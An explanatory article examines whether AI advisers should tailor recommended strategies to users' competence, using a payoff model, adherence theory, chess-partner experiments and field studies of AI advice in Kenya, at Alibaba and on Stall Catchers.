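# Should AI advisers recommend different strategies to beginners and experts?

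## What does it mean to fit a strategy to the user's competence?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot advise people on subjects including savings, medical treatment and software. The same assistant serves both beginners and professionals, and it often has little evidence of which it is advising. A *strategy* is the course of action that the assistant recommends, as distinct from the words that explain it. *Uniform advice* means recommending the same strategy to everyone with the same goals and circumstances. *Tailoring the strategy* means recommending different strategies to people of different competence, such as a less demanding one to those who seem less able.

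Suppose two people ask how to invest their first 10,000 dollars. Both are thirty, have steady jobs and no debts, will not need the money for decades, and could bear the same losses. One has never opened a brokerage account, and the other has worked for six years as an analyst at a pension fund. An assistant could tell both to buy a target-date fund, which holds a mix of stocks and bonds and shifts gradually toward bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. It might explain what a bond is only to the beginner. The assistant would then be tailoring only the explanation, since both people would own the same fund.

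The assistant could instead tailor the strategy, by recommending the target-date fund to the beginner and a mix of five funds to the analyst, who would restore each fund to a fixed share once a year. Even if the two answers are equally long and equally plain, the two people will own different things, do different amounts of work and probably finish with different sums. Or the assistant could tailor access, by describing the five-fund mix to the analyst and refusing to describe it to the beginner. A beginner who gets only a recommendation can still ask about the five funds and buy them, but one who is refused has to look elsewhere. These kinds of tailoring overlap in practice. For example, an assistant that simplifies its explanation by leaving out the five-fund mix also changes what the beginner is likely to do.

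### Choosing, carrying out, checking and correcting

*Competence* is how well a person can choose, carry out, check and correct a given strategy in a given domain. For the five-fund mix, choosing means knowing what each fund is for and whether the mix suits one's goals. Carrying it out means placing the orders, then doing so again every year. Checking means noticing that stocks have grown from 70% of the total to 85%, or that one fund charges far more than similar funds. Correcting means selling the right amount without incurring unnecessary tax or panicking and selling everything.

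A user can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone may follow a plan exactly for ten years without noticing that it stopped suiting them in the third. Checking matters even more when the plan comes from an AI system, which can be wrong. In a small interview study, *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), participants felt better equipped to spot and correct ChatGPT's mistakes on subjects they knew, such as programming for one and business-management software for another. The interviews did not measure how many errors they caught. Still, as assistants do more of the work of carrying out a plan, such as writing code or placing orders, checking and correcting make up more of the user's remaining work.

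Many accounts of how competence grows start from the work of the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an applied mathematician and a philosopher at Berkeley. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report for the US Air Force, they argued that learners begin with abstract rules and rely increasingly on concrete experience. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) revised the five levels and illustrated each with the example of a driver.

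| Level | How the person decides | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies fixed rules to features that anyone can recognize | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Adds patterns learned from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which settles what to attend to and what to ignore | Attends to speed on an exit ramp, then works out whether to brake |
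| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet curve, then decides how to slow it |
| Expert | Sees what matters and what to do about it | Lifts the foot and brakes without deliberating |

Dreyfus points out that a novice's rules fail when the setting changes. A driver who always shifts at the same speed stalls on a hill, and a chess player who always trades pieces to gain points falls for the opponent's sacrifice. An adviser therefore needs to give a novice rules that still work when the novice misreads the situation. People can probably use strategies with many parts only at the competent level, where they can first decide what to ignore. Fitting help to a learner's present level also carries a risk, according to the 1980 report, because sophisticated aids may improve performance at that level yet impede the learner's advance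 to the next.

The Dreyfus brothers drew their model from interviews with pilots, instruction manuals and performers' own descriptions, and they distrusted laboratory experiments as artificial. Gobet and Chassy object that no evidence shows distinct stages and that experts often do reason slowly, as when chess players search several moves ahead. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, describe a kind of deliberation that is specific to experts and differs from the novice's calculation. For giving advice, a gradual scale would work as well as distinct stages, provided that people at its two ends need different things.

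More importantly, a person's level of expertise varies from one question to another. Rousse and Dreyfus write that the stage at which a learner performs "is not rigidly determined", and that people who are competent or better may perform at a lower level when the situation is new to them. The pension-fund analyst may be an expert on bond prices and a novice on the tax treatment of a personal retirement account, though both come up in one conversation about the same 10,000 dollars. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of whether language models can estimate a user's expertise, reports that a prompt designed to estimate general expertise typically failed to predict expertise on the particular question. "Expert" and "beginner" are therefore shorthand for a person's level of expertise on one question.

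### Claims, guesses and evidence

An assistant may learn about a user's competence in several ways, which deserve very different amounts of trust. Competence is *claimed* when the user states it, for instance by writing "I'm an experienced investor". It is *inferred* when the assistant concludes it from the user's vocabulary. Inference from style is unreliable because, as *Clarify User Expertise* notes, anyone can copy a question full of jargon from the web. Competence is *demonstrated* when the user shows it by doing or explaining something, such as working out how much of each fund to sell. It is *verified* when someone else, such as an examining board or an employer, vouches for it.

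Medical educators have long made a similar distinction. *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, a review, describes Miller's pyramid, a scheme for assessing clinicians that rises from "knows" through "knows how" and "shows how" to "does". Later writers added "is trusted", for the decision to let a trainee work alone. In a text conversation, a good explanation is roughly evidence that a user "knows how". Working code or a record of past trades is closer to evidence of "shows how", if it is the user's own. The assistant can't see what the user does alone in a falling market unless the user reports it. So even demonstrated competence leaves some risk of *misclassification*, treating a beginner as an expert or the reverse.

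### Simple does not mean cautious

A *simple, robust strategy* has few steps and works almost as well when the user carries it out imperfectly. A *complex strategy* works better than a simple one when the user is skilled, but worse when the user misses or misjudges a step. A *crossover* occurs when the complex strategy is best for experts and the simple one is best for beginners. Not every choice has a crossover, and without one, differences in competence alone don't justify recommending different strategies.

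How much loss a person can bear and how much upkeep they can manage are separate questions. A single fund that holds the whole stock market is very simple, since the owner buys it and leaves it alone, but it is risky. A broad fund of US stocks lost roughly half its value between late 2007 and early 2009. A set of bonds that mature in successive years is cautious but takes some looking after, because the owner must replace each one on time. An assistant that responds to "I'm new to this" by moving the money into a savings account has confused simplicity with safety. A thirty-year-old beginner may well need stocks, but may not need to spread the money across five funds.

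### Four positions

People who favor tailoring the strategy treat competence as one of the user's circumstances, like income or when they need the money. On this view, a plan that earns more only if its owner rebalances it every year isn't better for someone who will forget. So they would have the adviser recommend a target-date fund to a beginner and a five-fund portfolio to an analyst.

Defenders of uniform advice reply that people with the same goals and means should get the same recommendation, explained in words each can follow. An adviser will sometimes misjudge competence, and may treat some groups worse than others as a result. A good explanation may also teach beginners enough to follow a strategy that had seemed too hard for them.

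An assistant can also give everyone the simple strategy first, including experts, and provide the complex one to anyone who asks. It then doesn't have to guess how competent the user is. Experts need an extra message or two to get the complex strategy, but supporters of this approach think the short delay is worth it to keep beginners away from plans they can't manage.

Finally, the assistant can set out the options, with the work and skill each requires, and let the user choose. The user knows better than the assistant whether they will look at the account once a year or once a decade. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, offers some general support for this approach in its aim to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. So does Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes an adviser who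 treats users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Neither passage specifically addresses competence. OpenAI also includes "choosing sensible defaults" among its principles, but a default that the user can override is closer to giving everyone the simple strategy first.

This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about factual questions, such as how accurately an assistant can judge competence and whether beginners know that they are beginners.

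### How assistants answer beginners and experts

The largest body of evidence on how assistants respond to users of different skill concerns the level of their answers. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) analyzed 25,033 English conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, from June 2024. They had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, rate each user's expertise from the user's side of the conversation, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and then rate Copilot's side on the same scale. The model rated 63.9% of users as novices and only 1.6% as experts. It rated Copilot's side at one of the top two levels in 77% of conversations (34.9% proficient and 42.4% expert), mostly with users it had rated well below that.

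Satisfaction, which a language model also estimated from the text, tended to be higher when Copilot gave proficient or expert answers, whatever the user's own level. It fell when the answer was below the user's level, and on average it turned negative once the user was a full level above Copilot. The correlation between satisfaction and the user's lead over Copilot was −0.29 on complex tasks but only −0.04 on simple ones. Novices, however, wrote more when Copilot answered at novice level, even though they tended to be more satisfied with proficient or expert answers.

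The labels are rough. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found the five levels so hard to tell apart that they used three instead, and with those they agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. The results are also correlational, as Palta and colleagues acknowledge, and users can be satisfied without being well advised. A beginner may like an expert-level answer and then carry it out badly after the conversation ends, so the failure wouldn't appear in the data.

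The study has a more basic limit on the question of strategy, because it rates the level of answers and not the strategies they recommend. An expert-level answer full of evidence on fees and market returns may recommend a single index fund, while a chatty novice-level answer may recommend trading options. The 77% figure therefore doesn't show how many beginners received plans that were too complex for them. The conversations are also two and a half years old, and several generations of models have come out since.

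Newer data suggest that at least one assistant matches its users more closely. For the January 2026 edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic examined a million conversations with Claude from November 2025 and had Claude estimate the years of schooling needed to understand each side. The average levels for prompts and answers had a correlation of about 0.93, both across 117 countries and across 50 US states. This may partly reflect subject matter, since questions and answers about software are harder to read than those about household chores. Like the Copilot study, this one measures language rather than the strategies recommended.

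In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) examined the recommendations themselves. They invented 1,000 client profiles, each with one of five levels of investment experience from "none" to "extensive", and asked four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, to build a portfolio for each client from a menu of 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models to see which client characteristics best predicted the portfolios. Clients' stated risk tolerance was the strongest predictor, with 54% to 88% of the predictive weight for stocks, depending on the model. Broadly, the OpenAI models gave stocks to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative.

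Experience was not the strongest predictor for any type of investment, even target-date funds, which require the least from an investor of the available options. Ross and Lo published only the strongest predictor for each type, so experience may have had some smaller influence. The profiles also gave experience only as a label, without evidence of competence, and a model might respond differently to a client who had demonstrated it.

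## When does the best strategy depend on who will carry it out?

A small payoff model shows when a choice has a crossover. Suppose a simple strategy is worth 60 points to any user, where points could stand for savings, health or working software. A complex strategy is worth 100 points to a user who carries it out properly and 20 to one who doesn't. Let c be the user's competence at the complex strategy, measured as the chance that they carry it out properly.

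### The break-even point

On average the complex strategy is worth 100c + 20(1 − c), or 20 + 80c. It equals the simple strategy's 60 points when

c = (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5.

Users with a c above 0.5 do better with the complex strategy, and users below 0.5 with the simple one. The break-even point also depends on how many points the user gets when the complex strategy fails. If failure left the user with 50 points instead of 20, the break-even point would fall to 0.2, and many beginners could reasonably try the complex strategy. If failure left the user with −100 points, it would rise to 0.8.

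Now suppose that half the users are beginners with c = 0.3 and half are experts with c = 0.9.

| Policy | Beginners | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple for everyone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Complex for everyone | 44 | 92 | 68 |
| Perfect tailoring | 60 | 92 | 76 |

Perfect tailoring beats the better uniform policy by 8 points, and an assistant that sometimes misclassifies users would gain less. Defenders of uniform advice also have to choose which strategy to give everyone. In the table, experts score 32 points higher with the complex strategy than with the simple one, while beginners score 16 points lower. Giving everyone the complex strategy produces the higher average, but people who care most about protecting beginners might still reject it.

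The benefit of tailoring also depends on the mix of users. If nine users in ten are beginners, simple advice for everyone averages 60, and perfect tailoring raises that only to about 63. If nine in ten are experts, complex advice for everyone averages about 87, and tailoring adds less than 2 points. With these payoffs, tailoring helps most when two-thirds of users are beginners, adding nearly 11 points, because the two uniform policies are then equally good. There is therefore much less reason to tailor advice in a tool that only pension-fund analysts use than in an assistant open to the public.

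### Without a crossover, tailoring gains nothing

Suppose the beginners were better than that, with c = 0.6. The complex strategy would be worth 68 points to them and 92 to the experts. Experts would gain 32 points over the simple strategy and beginners only 8, but both groups should use the complex one. Perfect tailoring would therefore average 80 points, the same as recommending the complex strategy to everyone. Tailoring would also add nothing if the simple strategy were worth 95 points. The break-even value of c would then be about 0.94, so even experts, with c = 0.9, should use the simple strategy.

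A crossover therefore requires some users above the break-even point and others below it. Medical statisticians call such a crossover a qualitative interaction. *Quint*, a package for the statistics language R, searches trial data for subgroups of patients who do better on different treatments. To justify tailoring, a trial would have to show that beginners did better with the simple strategy, not only that experts gained more from the complex one.

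### Why complex strategies fail in unskilled hands

Small differences in skill can put people on opposite sides of the break-even point because errors compound. If a strategy has ten steps, a user who gets each step right 99% of the time completes all ten about 90% of the time, while one who gets each step right 89% of the time completes all ten only about 31% of the time. These users are close to the expert and the beginner in the table, though watching them perform any single step would reveal little difference.

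This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the result. In many real strategies, some mistakes do little harm. An investor who forgets to rebalance for one year usually loses little, whereas one who sells everything during a crash may lose a lot. The case against a strategy therefore depends on the number of steps at which a mistake does lasting damage, which may be much smaller than the total.

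Users can also catch their mistakes. If the user who gets each step right 95% of the time notices and repairs four out of five slips, the effective rate rises to 99% per step, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 60% to 90%. But repair takes skill of its own. In a 2022 talk for Never Work in Theory, a series on software research, Marian Petre said that a person must know that an error has occurred, identify both what went wrong and what should have happened, and understand how to undo the effects. A beginner who buys the wrong bond fund may not realize it, since the account shows a normal balance and no error message.

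Research on intensive care suggests that much of the difference between experts and trainees is in how well they recover from errors. Patel, Cohen and colleagues found in *Recovery at the edge of error* that senior physicians and residents (doctors still in specialist training) all made errors, though of different kinds, and that the experts corrected errors as soon as they detected them. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines, also says that clinicians at every level make errors and that experts' errors are easier to recover from, but it adds that absolute beginners make significantly more. Even the residents in such research have years of training, so the gap between an expert and a member of the public is probably wider.

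When an AI agent carries out some of the steps, c is the chance that the user and the agent together get the strategy right. With a reliable agent, a beginner's c may exceed the break-even point for a strategy that would be far too hard for them alone, provided that they can notice when the agent goes wrong.

### Advice that people only partly follow

People who can carry out a recommendation may still choose not to, or may follow only part of it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose pension portfolios. About 28% to 40% of the difference between AI recommendations appeared in participants' final portfolios. Differences in how concentrated the recommended portfolios were, or in how much return they offered for their risk, had no detectable effect. Participants apparently moved partway toward the advice without reproducing the balance that made one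 recommendation better than another.

In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) worked out what an adviser should recommend to people like these. Their model has four parts.

1. The *baseline policy* is what the person already does. A policy here is a rule that assigns an action to every situation that could arise.
2. The *recommended policy* is what the adviser proposes for each of those situations.
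3. The *adherence level*, written θ (theta), runs from 0 for someone who never follows the advice to 1 for someone who always does.
4. The *effective policy* is what the person actually does. It equals θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy. At θ = 0.9, for instance, the person follows the advice in nine situations out of ten and falls back on habit in the tenth.

The adviser should choose the recommendation that works best given what people will actually do after receiving it, which may not be the one that would work best if everyone followed it.

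Their smallest example has two decisions in a row. They suggest imagining an algorithm advising a doctor to try an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor first chooses between a familiar treatment and the new one, then chooses how to continue. Either treatment leads to a result worth 0.5 if continued well, and to no later benefit if continued badly. The new one also adds an early benefit of 0.05. The doctor's habit is to choose the familiar treatment and continue it well, for a total of 0.5. The ideal recommendation is to choose the new treatment and continue it well, for 0.55. But a doctor who starts the new treatment and then falls back on habit will continue it badly.

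If the doctor follows the advice 90% of the time at each decision, four things can happen.

| First decision | Second decision | Chance | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | Follows the advice | 81% | 0.55 |
| Follows the advice | Falls back on habit | 9% | 0.05 |
| Falls back on habit | Follows the advice | 9% | 0 |
| Falls back on habit | Falls back on habit | 1% | 0.50 |

The average is 0.455, which is worse than the 0.5 the doctor would have achieved with no advice. The habit and the recommendation each work on their own, but mixing them can leave the doctor halfway through a plan without knowing the rest of it.

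The third row shows a flaw that the adviser could fix. The algorithm gives bad instructions for continuing the familiar treatment, which do no harm under perfect adherence because the situation never arises. With good instructions for that case, the average rises to exactly 0.5, the same as with no advice. Even then, the new treatment is worth recommending only to doctors who follow the advice more than 90% of the time. The break-even formula from the payoff model gives the same answer: (0.5 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.9. The threshold is high because success adds only 0.05 to what the doctor already had, while failure takes away 0.45.

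Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level between 0 and 1, however close to 1, and any size of loss, there is a problem in which the ideal recommendation leaves people worse off than their habits by that amount. These are worst cases, and the losses in their simulations were much smaller. In a problem about when to repair a machine, ignoring partial adherence reduced the return by up to 13% of the best achievable. In a simplified medical problem, the reduction was up to 6.5% when the doctor habitually gave a low dose, and almost nothing when the doctor habitually gave a high one. An adviser therefore needs some idea of what a user does when not following the advice, since one beginner may leave the money in a savings account while another buys whatever stock is in the news.

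The adviser often doesn't know θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that an adviser who wants the best worst-case result should plan for the lowest plausible value. This protects the people least likely to follow through, but it can lead to worse results for everyone else. In the payoff model, the same caution about c would mean planning for c = 0.3 and giving everyone the simple strategy, for an average payoff of 60, when the complex one would average 68.

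Adherence doesn't affect what the adviser should recommend in the special case where each decision stands alone, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. The person loses something each time they ignore the advice, but this doesn't change the situation in which the next advice applies, so the best recommendation is the same at every θ. A saver who asks each month which account pays the most interest, and can move the money freely, is in roughly this position. The adviser should name the best account whether or not the saver is likely to act on it.

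Adherence is related to competence but isn't the same thing. A nervous beginner may try to follow every instruction and still get several wrong. An expert may also have good reasons to ignore an instruction. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, who packed some orders in smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress. Their model can represent such useful deviations, but it treats every deviation as a return to habit. A beginner who misreads an instruction may do something that is neither the habit nor the advice. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more general model, in which each recommendation can lead to any action with some probability. In that model, c would be the probability that a user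 who gets the complex recommendation does what it requires.

Some evidence suggests that designing advice around what people will do with it improves results. In a later project at Alibaba, researchers changed the recommended box for orders where workers would probably have overruled the algorithm, and packing time fell by 4.5%. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) reports randomized experiments in which people managed a virtual kitchen. An algorithm compared players' usual choices with the best possible ones and selected the single if-then rule that would improve results most if players adopted it. Players who saw this tip did better than those who saw no tip or tips chosen by simpler methods. Following even one tip can take skill, though. Lee and Sinchaisri studied people who didn't adopt such tips in a similar kitchen game, and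 they point out that a player has to turn a general tip into many separate decisions.

### Chess partners of different strength

Chess programs allow a more direct test, because researchers can set the weaker partner's skill and repeat the game thousands of times. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build strong programs whose moves a weak partner could follow up. Their standard strong program was Leela, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero that plays better than any human. The weak partner was Maia 1100, which imitates players rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, near the 20th percentile there.

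*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes training Maia on human games to predict the move that a person of a given rating would make. The researchers also tried limiting how far ahead Stockfish, another top program, could search, but these weakened versions predicted weak players' moves less well than the full-strength version did. Beginners make their own kinds of mistakes, so an adviser can't predict them just by imagining an expert with less time to think.

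Hamade and colleagues used two team formats. In the *tag team*, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In *hand and brain*, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner decides which knight to move and where. The tag team is more like handing over a half-finished plan, while hand and brain is closer to advice, since the weak partner carries out an incomplete instruction.

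They built three kinds of agent to play the strong partner. The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. The expector agent considers who might play the next moves and how, then picks the option with the best average chance of winning. The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with extra training on games played in the team format. Each agent, paired with Maia 1100, played against a team of Leela and Maia 1100. The scores below are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win.

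| Agent | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | about 56 | 14 |
| Attuned | 55 | about 56 | 4.5 to 12.5 |

All three agents were better partners than Leela, though they lost heavily to it in ordinary chess. Being weak wasn't enough to make a good partner, since Maia itself scored only 7.5% in the strong role of the tag team and 27.5% in hand and brain. In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points in winning chances, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its partner's moves gave up only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

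Hamade and colleagues also built a second set of agents for Maia 1900, a much stronger partner, and tried both sets with both partners. In all six comparisons (three agents in two formats), the agent built for a given partner scored higher with that partner than the other agent did, though some of the differences were small. Agents built for the stronger partner still beat Leela's team when paired with the weaker one, but agents built for the weaker partner lost to Leela's team in three of six cases when paired with the stronger one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the agents built for the weaker partner were playing risky moves to exploit weak opponents, and that the better players didn't fall for them.

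Such tricks make the results harder to apply to advice, because a person saving for retirement has no weak opponent to fool. In the tag team, a version of the expector that aimed only to help its own partner scored 57%, while one that aimed only to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5%. The 57% score is the better guide to how much tailored advice could help.

The agents also had unusually good information about their partners. When the expector used a general model of players at about the right rating, but its partner was a model of one particular person, its median score across 23 partners was 53.3%. When the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, as strong as Maia 1100 but with a very different style, the expector and attuned agents both scored 44%. Information about a partner's skill didn't help much without information about the kinds of mistakes that partner made. Similarly, knowing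 that two people who ask for investment advice are beginners may not help an adviser much if one tends to panic and the other is forgetful.

Games between programs can show that the best recommendation depends on who carries it out, even when the goal and the starting position are the same, but not how often this happens in finance, medicine or coding, or how large the effect is with people. Unlike a person, Maia can't read an explanation, ask a question, learn from one game to the next or lose trust in its partner. Hamade and colleagues left experiments with human players to future work. Such experiments look feasible, since in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 members of a chess club, from novices to advanced players, played hand and brain with a Maia partner. But that study was about when people switch roles and didn't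 compare advice for different skill levels.

People can also benefit from advice in ways that these programs can't. For *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues gave players of the board game Diplomacy advice from CICERO, an AI system that plays at a superhuman level. Over a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes surpass them, and players could benefit from just reading the advice even if they didn't follow it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, recounts former world champion Garry Kasparov's observation that skill at directing several chess programs could make up for weaker play. A beginner at a task may therefore be quite good at using an AI adviser, and have a higher c than their knowledge of the task alone would suggest.

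## Do beginners and experts gain differently from the same AI advice?

A field experiment in Kenya provides the most useful evidence so far of what people do with advice when their own income depends on it, which chess programs can't show. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen half got a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest got links to standard business guides, which they apparently hardly used. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could reply with a number to learn more about one of them.

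### Business advice that widened the gap

The researchers surveyed owners about their revenue and profits three times before the experiment and four times after it began, and combined the answers into one index. As planned, they compared owners whose businesses started out above the median with those whose businesses started out below it. The effects below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results varied among owners.

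| Owners | Estimated effect of the assistant | 95% confidence interval | Rough equivalent in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No detectable change |
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

The loss among weaker owners is fairly well established. The gain among stronger owners is less certain, since its interval includes zero, but the two groups did respond differently. This looks like a crossover, but between having the assistant and not having it, rather than between a simple strategy and a complex one. Past revenue is also only a rough measure of competence, because a capable owner may have a bad location.

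In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they concluded that the difference came from which advice the owners chose to implement, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners picked suggestions that fitted their circumstances.

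The online appendix by Otis and colleagues gives some support for this. The median owner received 15 pieces of advice in both the weaker and stronger halves. When weaker owners described changes to their business, access to the assistant raised the share who mentioned discounts or advertising from 41% to about 53%. It did not raise the share among stronger owners. Stronger owners with the assistant also used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "headphones" and "rabbit", which suggests they made more specific changes.

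However, 55% of stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising even without the assistant. Weaker owners who had it were therefore only catching up with what stronger owners already did, so these tactics can't be bad for every business. They may do harm only when an owner uses them at the wrong time or cuts prices too far. The researchers didn't measure that, and their explanation is plausible but unproven.

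Two chat logs in the appendix illustrate the difference. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The seller picked flexible pricing from five suggestions, and the AI then listed options that included bulk discounts and buy-one-get-one-free offers, even though each liter now cost the seller more. Later the seller asked what else to stock, chose other dairy products, and asked how to find suppliers. The seller came back with no reliable supplier, and customers didn't like the new products.

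A fast-food owner from the stronger half, whose shop stood beside a minibus terminus, got a similar list but objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and might put off customers on low incomes, and that community events would require capital. The owner discussed the remaining ideas with staff, tried a special menu, and asked about replacing the whole menu only after the trial had brought in fair returns. When the assistant recommended collecting feedback, the owner replied that some customers were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not be reliable. The appendix doesn't include either owner's earnings, so the two cases show how the owners used advice differently but not how much either approach helped their businesses.

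The Kenyan results suggest that an assistant should rank the options for weaker users, or offer them only one or two. Otis and colleagues didn't test this, since every owner got three to five suggestions regardless of past performance. The assistant also may not need to tailor its advice to the owner's ability. If it can tell that a price cut would hurt a particular business, it should leave out that suggestion however capable the owner is. Giving only weaker owners a shorter list makes sense if stronger owners benefit from the longer one, perhaps because they know things about their customers that the assistant doesn't. Holtz instead suggests supplementing the AI's advice with human coaches.

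### Assistants that helped the weakest most

In other settings the weakest performers have gained the most. In early 2024 Alibaba tested an AI assistant with 5,940 customer-service workers who handled refunds, returns and similar problems by text chat. About half, chosen at random, saw a suggested diagnosis and solution for each customer, which they could send with one click, edit or ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assistant raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.04 points on a five-point scale but didn't change how often customers came back with the same problem.

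Ni and colleagues then sorted the workers into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the test. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points in the lowest fifth, 0.19 in the next and 0.08 in the middle. It made no clear difference in the second-highest fifth and lowered ratings by 0.28 points in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also became slightly more likely to return with the same problem. These workers used the suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth. When they did use the assistant, they spent more time in other customers' chats and took about 9% longer to respond, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted their routines. None of the workers had been in the job for a year, so even the top fifth were newcomers, and the study provides little evidence about veterans.

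Luck may account for part of this pattern through regression to the mean. Some workers are in the lowest fifth because they had a bad month, and their ratings would recover without any help, just as some in the top fifth would fall. Subtracting the recovery of similar workers who had no assistant should remove this distortion and leave an effect smaller than the rise itself. But in the lowest fifth, treated workers' ratings rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect was 0.81. The true gap between the weakest and strongest workers' gains may therefore be smaller than the estimates suggest. The average effect doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on sorting workers by past ratings.

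*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller experiment in which every answer was right or wrong. The 58 participants were volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps Alzheimer's research by judging from videos of blood vessels in mouse brains whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Each volunteer judged 40 videos alone and later, after some practice, 40 with a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time.

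| Volunteers | Number | Correct alone | Correct with the assistant | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% | About 64% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% | About 40% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% | About 20% |

Luck explains less here because the low performers had also scored only 53% in an earlier practice round. Fifteen of the 16 improved with the assistant. In the middle group, 20 people improved and 11 got worse.

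The table also implies that always following the assistant would have helped low performers and hurt high performers, though Inkpen and colleagues didn't test this. A volunteer who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, which is 8 points above the low performers' average with the assistant and 13 points below the high performers'. The middle group's average would have barely changed. So a low performer might have done best if told to always follow the assistant, while a high performer needed to keep using their own judgment.

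Inkpen and colleagues varied the kind of mistakes the assistant made. One version made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels. Another caught 95% of the stalled vessels but wrongly flagged 45% of the flowing ones, and a third correctly identified 95% of the flowing vessels but missed 45% of the stalled ones. All three were right 75% of the time overall. Low performers did about equally well with all three versions, as did high performers. Middle performers rose from 70% to 80% with the version that caught most stalled vessels, but gained only about 4 points with either of the others. They were already good at recognizing flowing vessels, so they could reject many of the false alarms and learn from the correct warnings. Only eight middle performers used that version, but the result agrees with the chess experiments, where a good partner had to fit the player's particular mistakes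 as well as their general level.

### Checkable answers and open-ended choices

The results of these studies most likely differ because the tasks were different. When a task has two possible answers and the assistant is right more often than the user, copying the assistant helps, and the weakest users have the most to gain. Alibaba's workers had more than two options, but company rules limited what they could offer a customer, and they could carry out a suggestion by sending a message. In tasks like these, users can benefit from advice that they couldn't have produced and only partly understand.

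The Kenyan owners had to do much more. They received several suggestions of mixed quality and had to pick one, adapt it to their business and keep it going for weeks. An owner whose sales fell after a discount couldn't easily tell whether the discount was the cause. Otis and colleagues make a similar argument in their appendix, noting that earlier experiments with generative AI mostly used well-defined tasks, which left little room for the user's judgment. In the payoff model, an assistant raises c, the chance of carrying out a strategy properly, when it takes over the hard steps, but in Kenya it left most of those steps to the owners.

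This explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, including the country, the outcome measured and how good the AI was. A better test would give the same people both kinds of task with the same assistant. The results for top performers at Alibaba also show that not everyone gains, even on a narrow task. Still, the comparison gives an adviser reason to consider the question as well as the person asking it. A beginner who asks which of two forms to file may need only the answer, but one who asks how to make a shop profitable may need help choosing among answers.

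All of these results predate the current generation of AI. Harvard Business School's AI Institute places the Kenyan study early in the generative AI era. The Alibaba paper is dated November 2026, but its experiment ended in February 2024, and Inkpen and colleagues only simulated an assistant. Today's models give better advice and can do more of the work, which may help weaker users the most. They can also propose more ambitious plans, but an owner still has to decide which ones suit the business.

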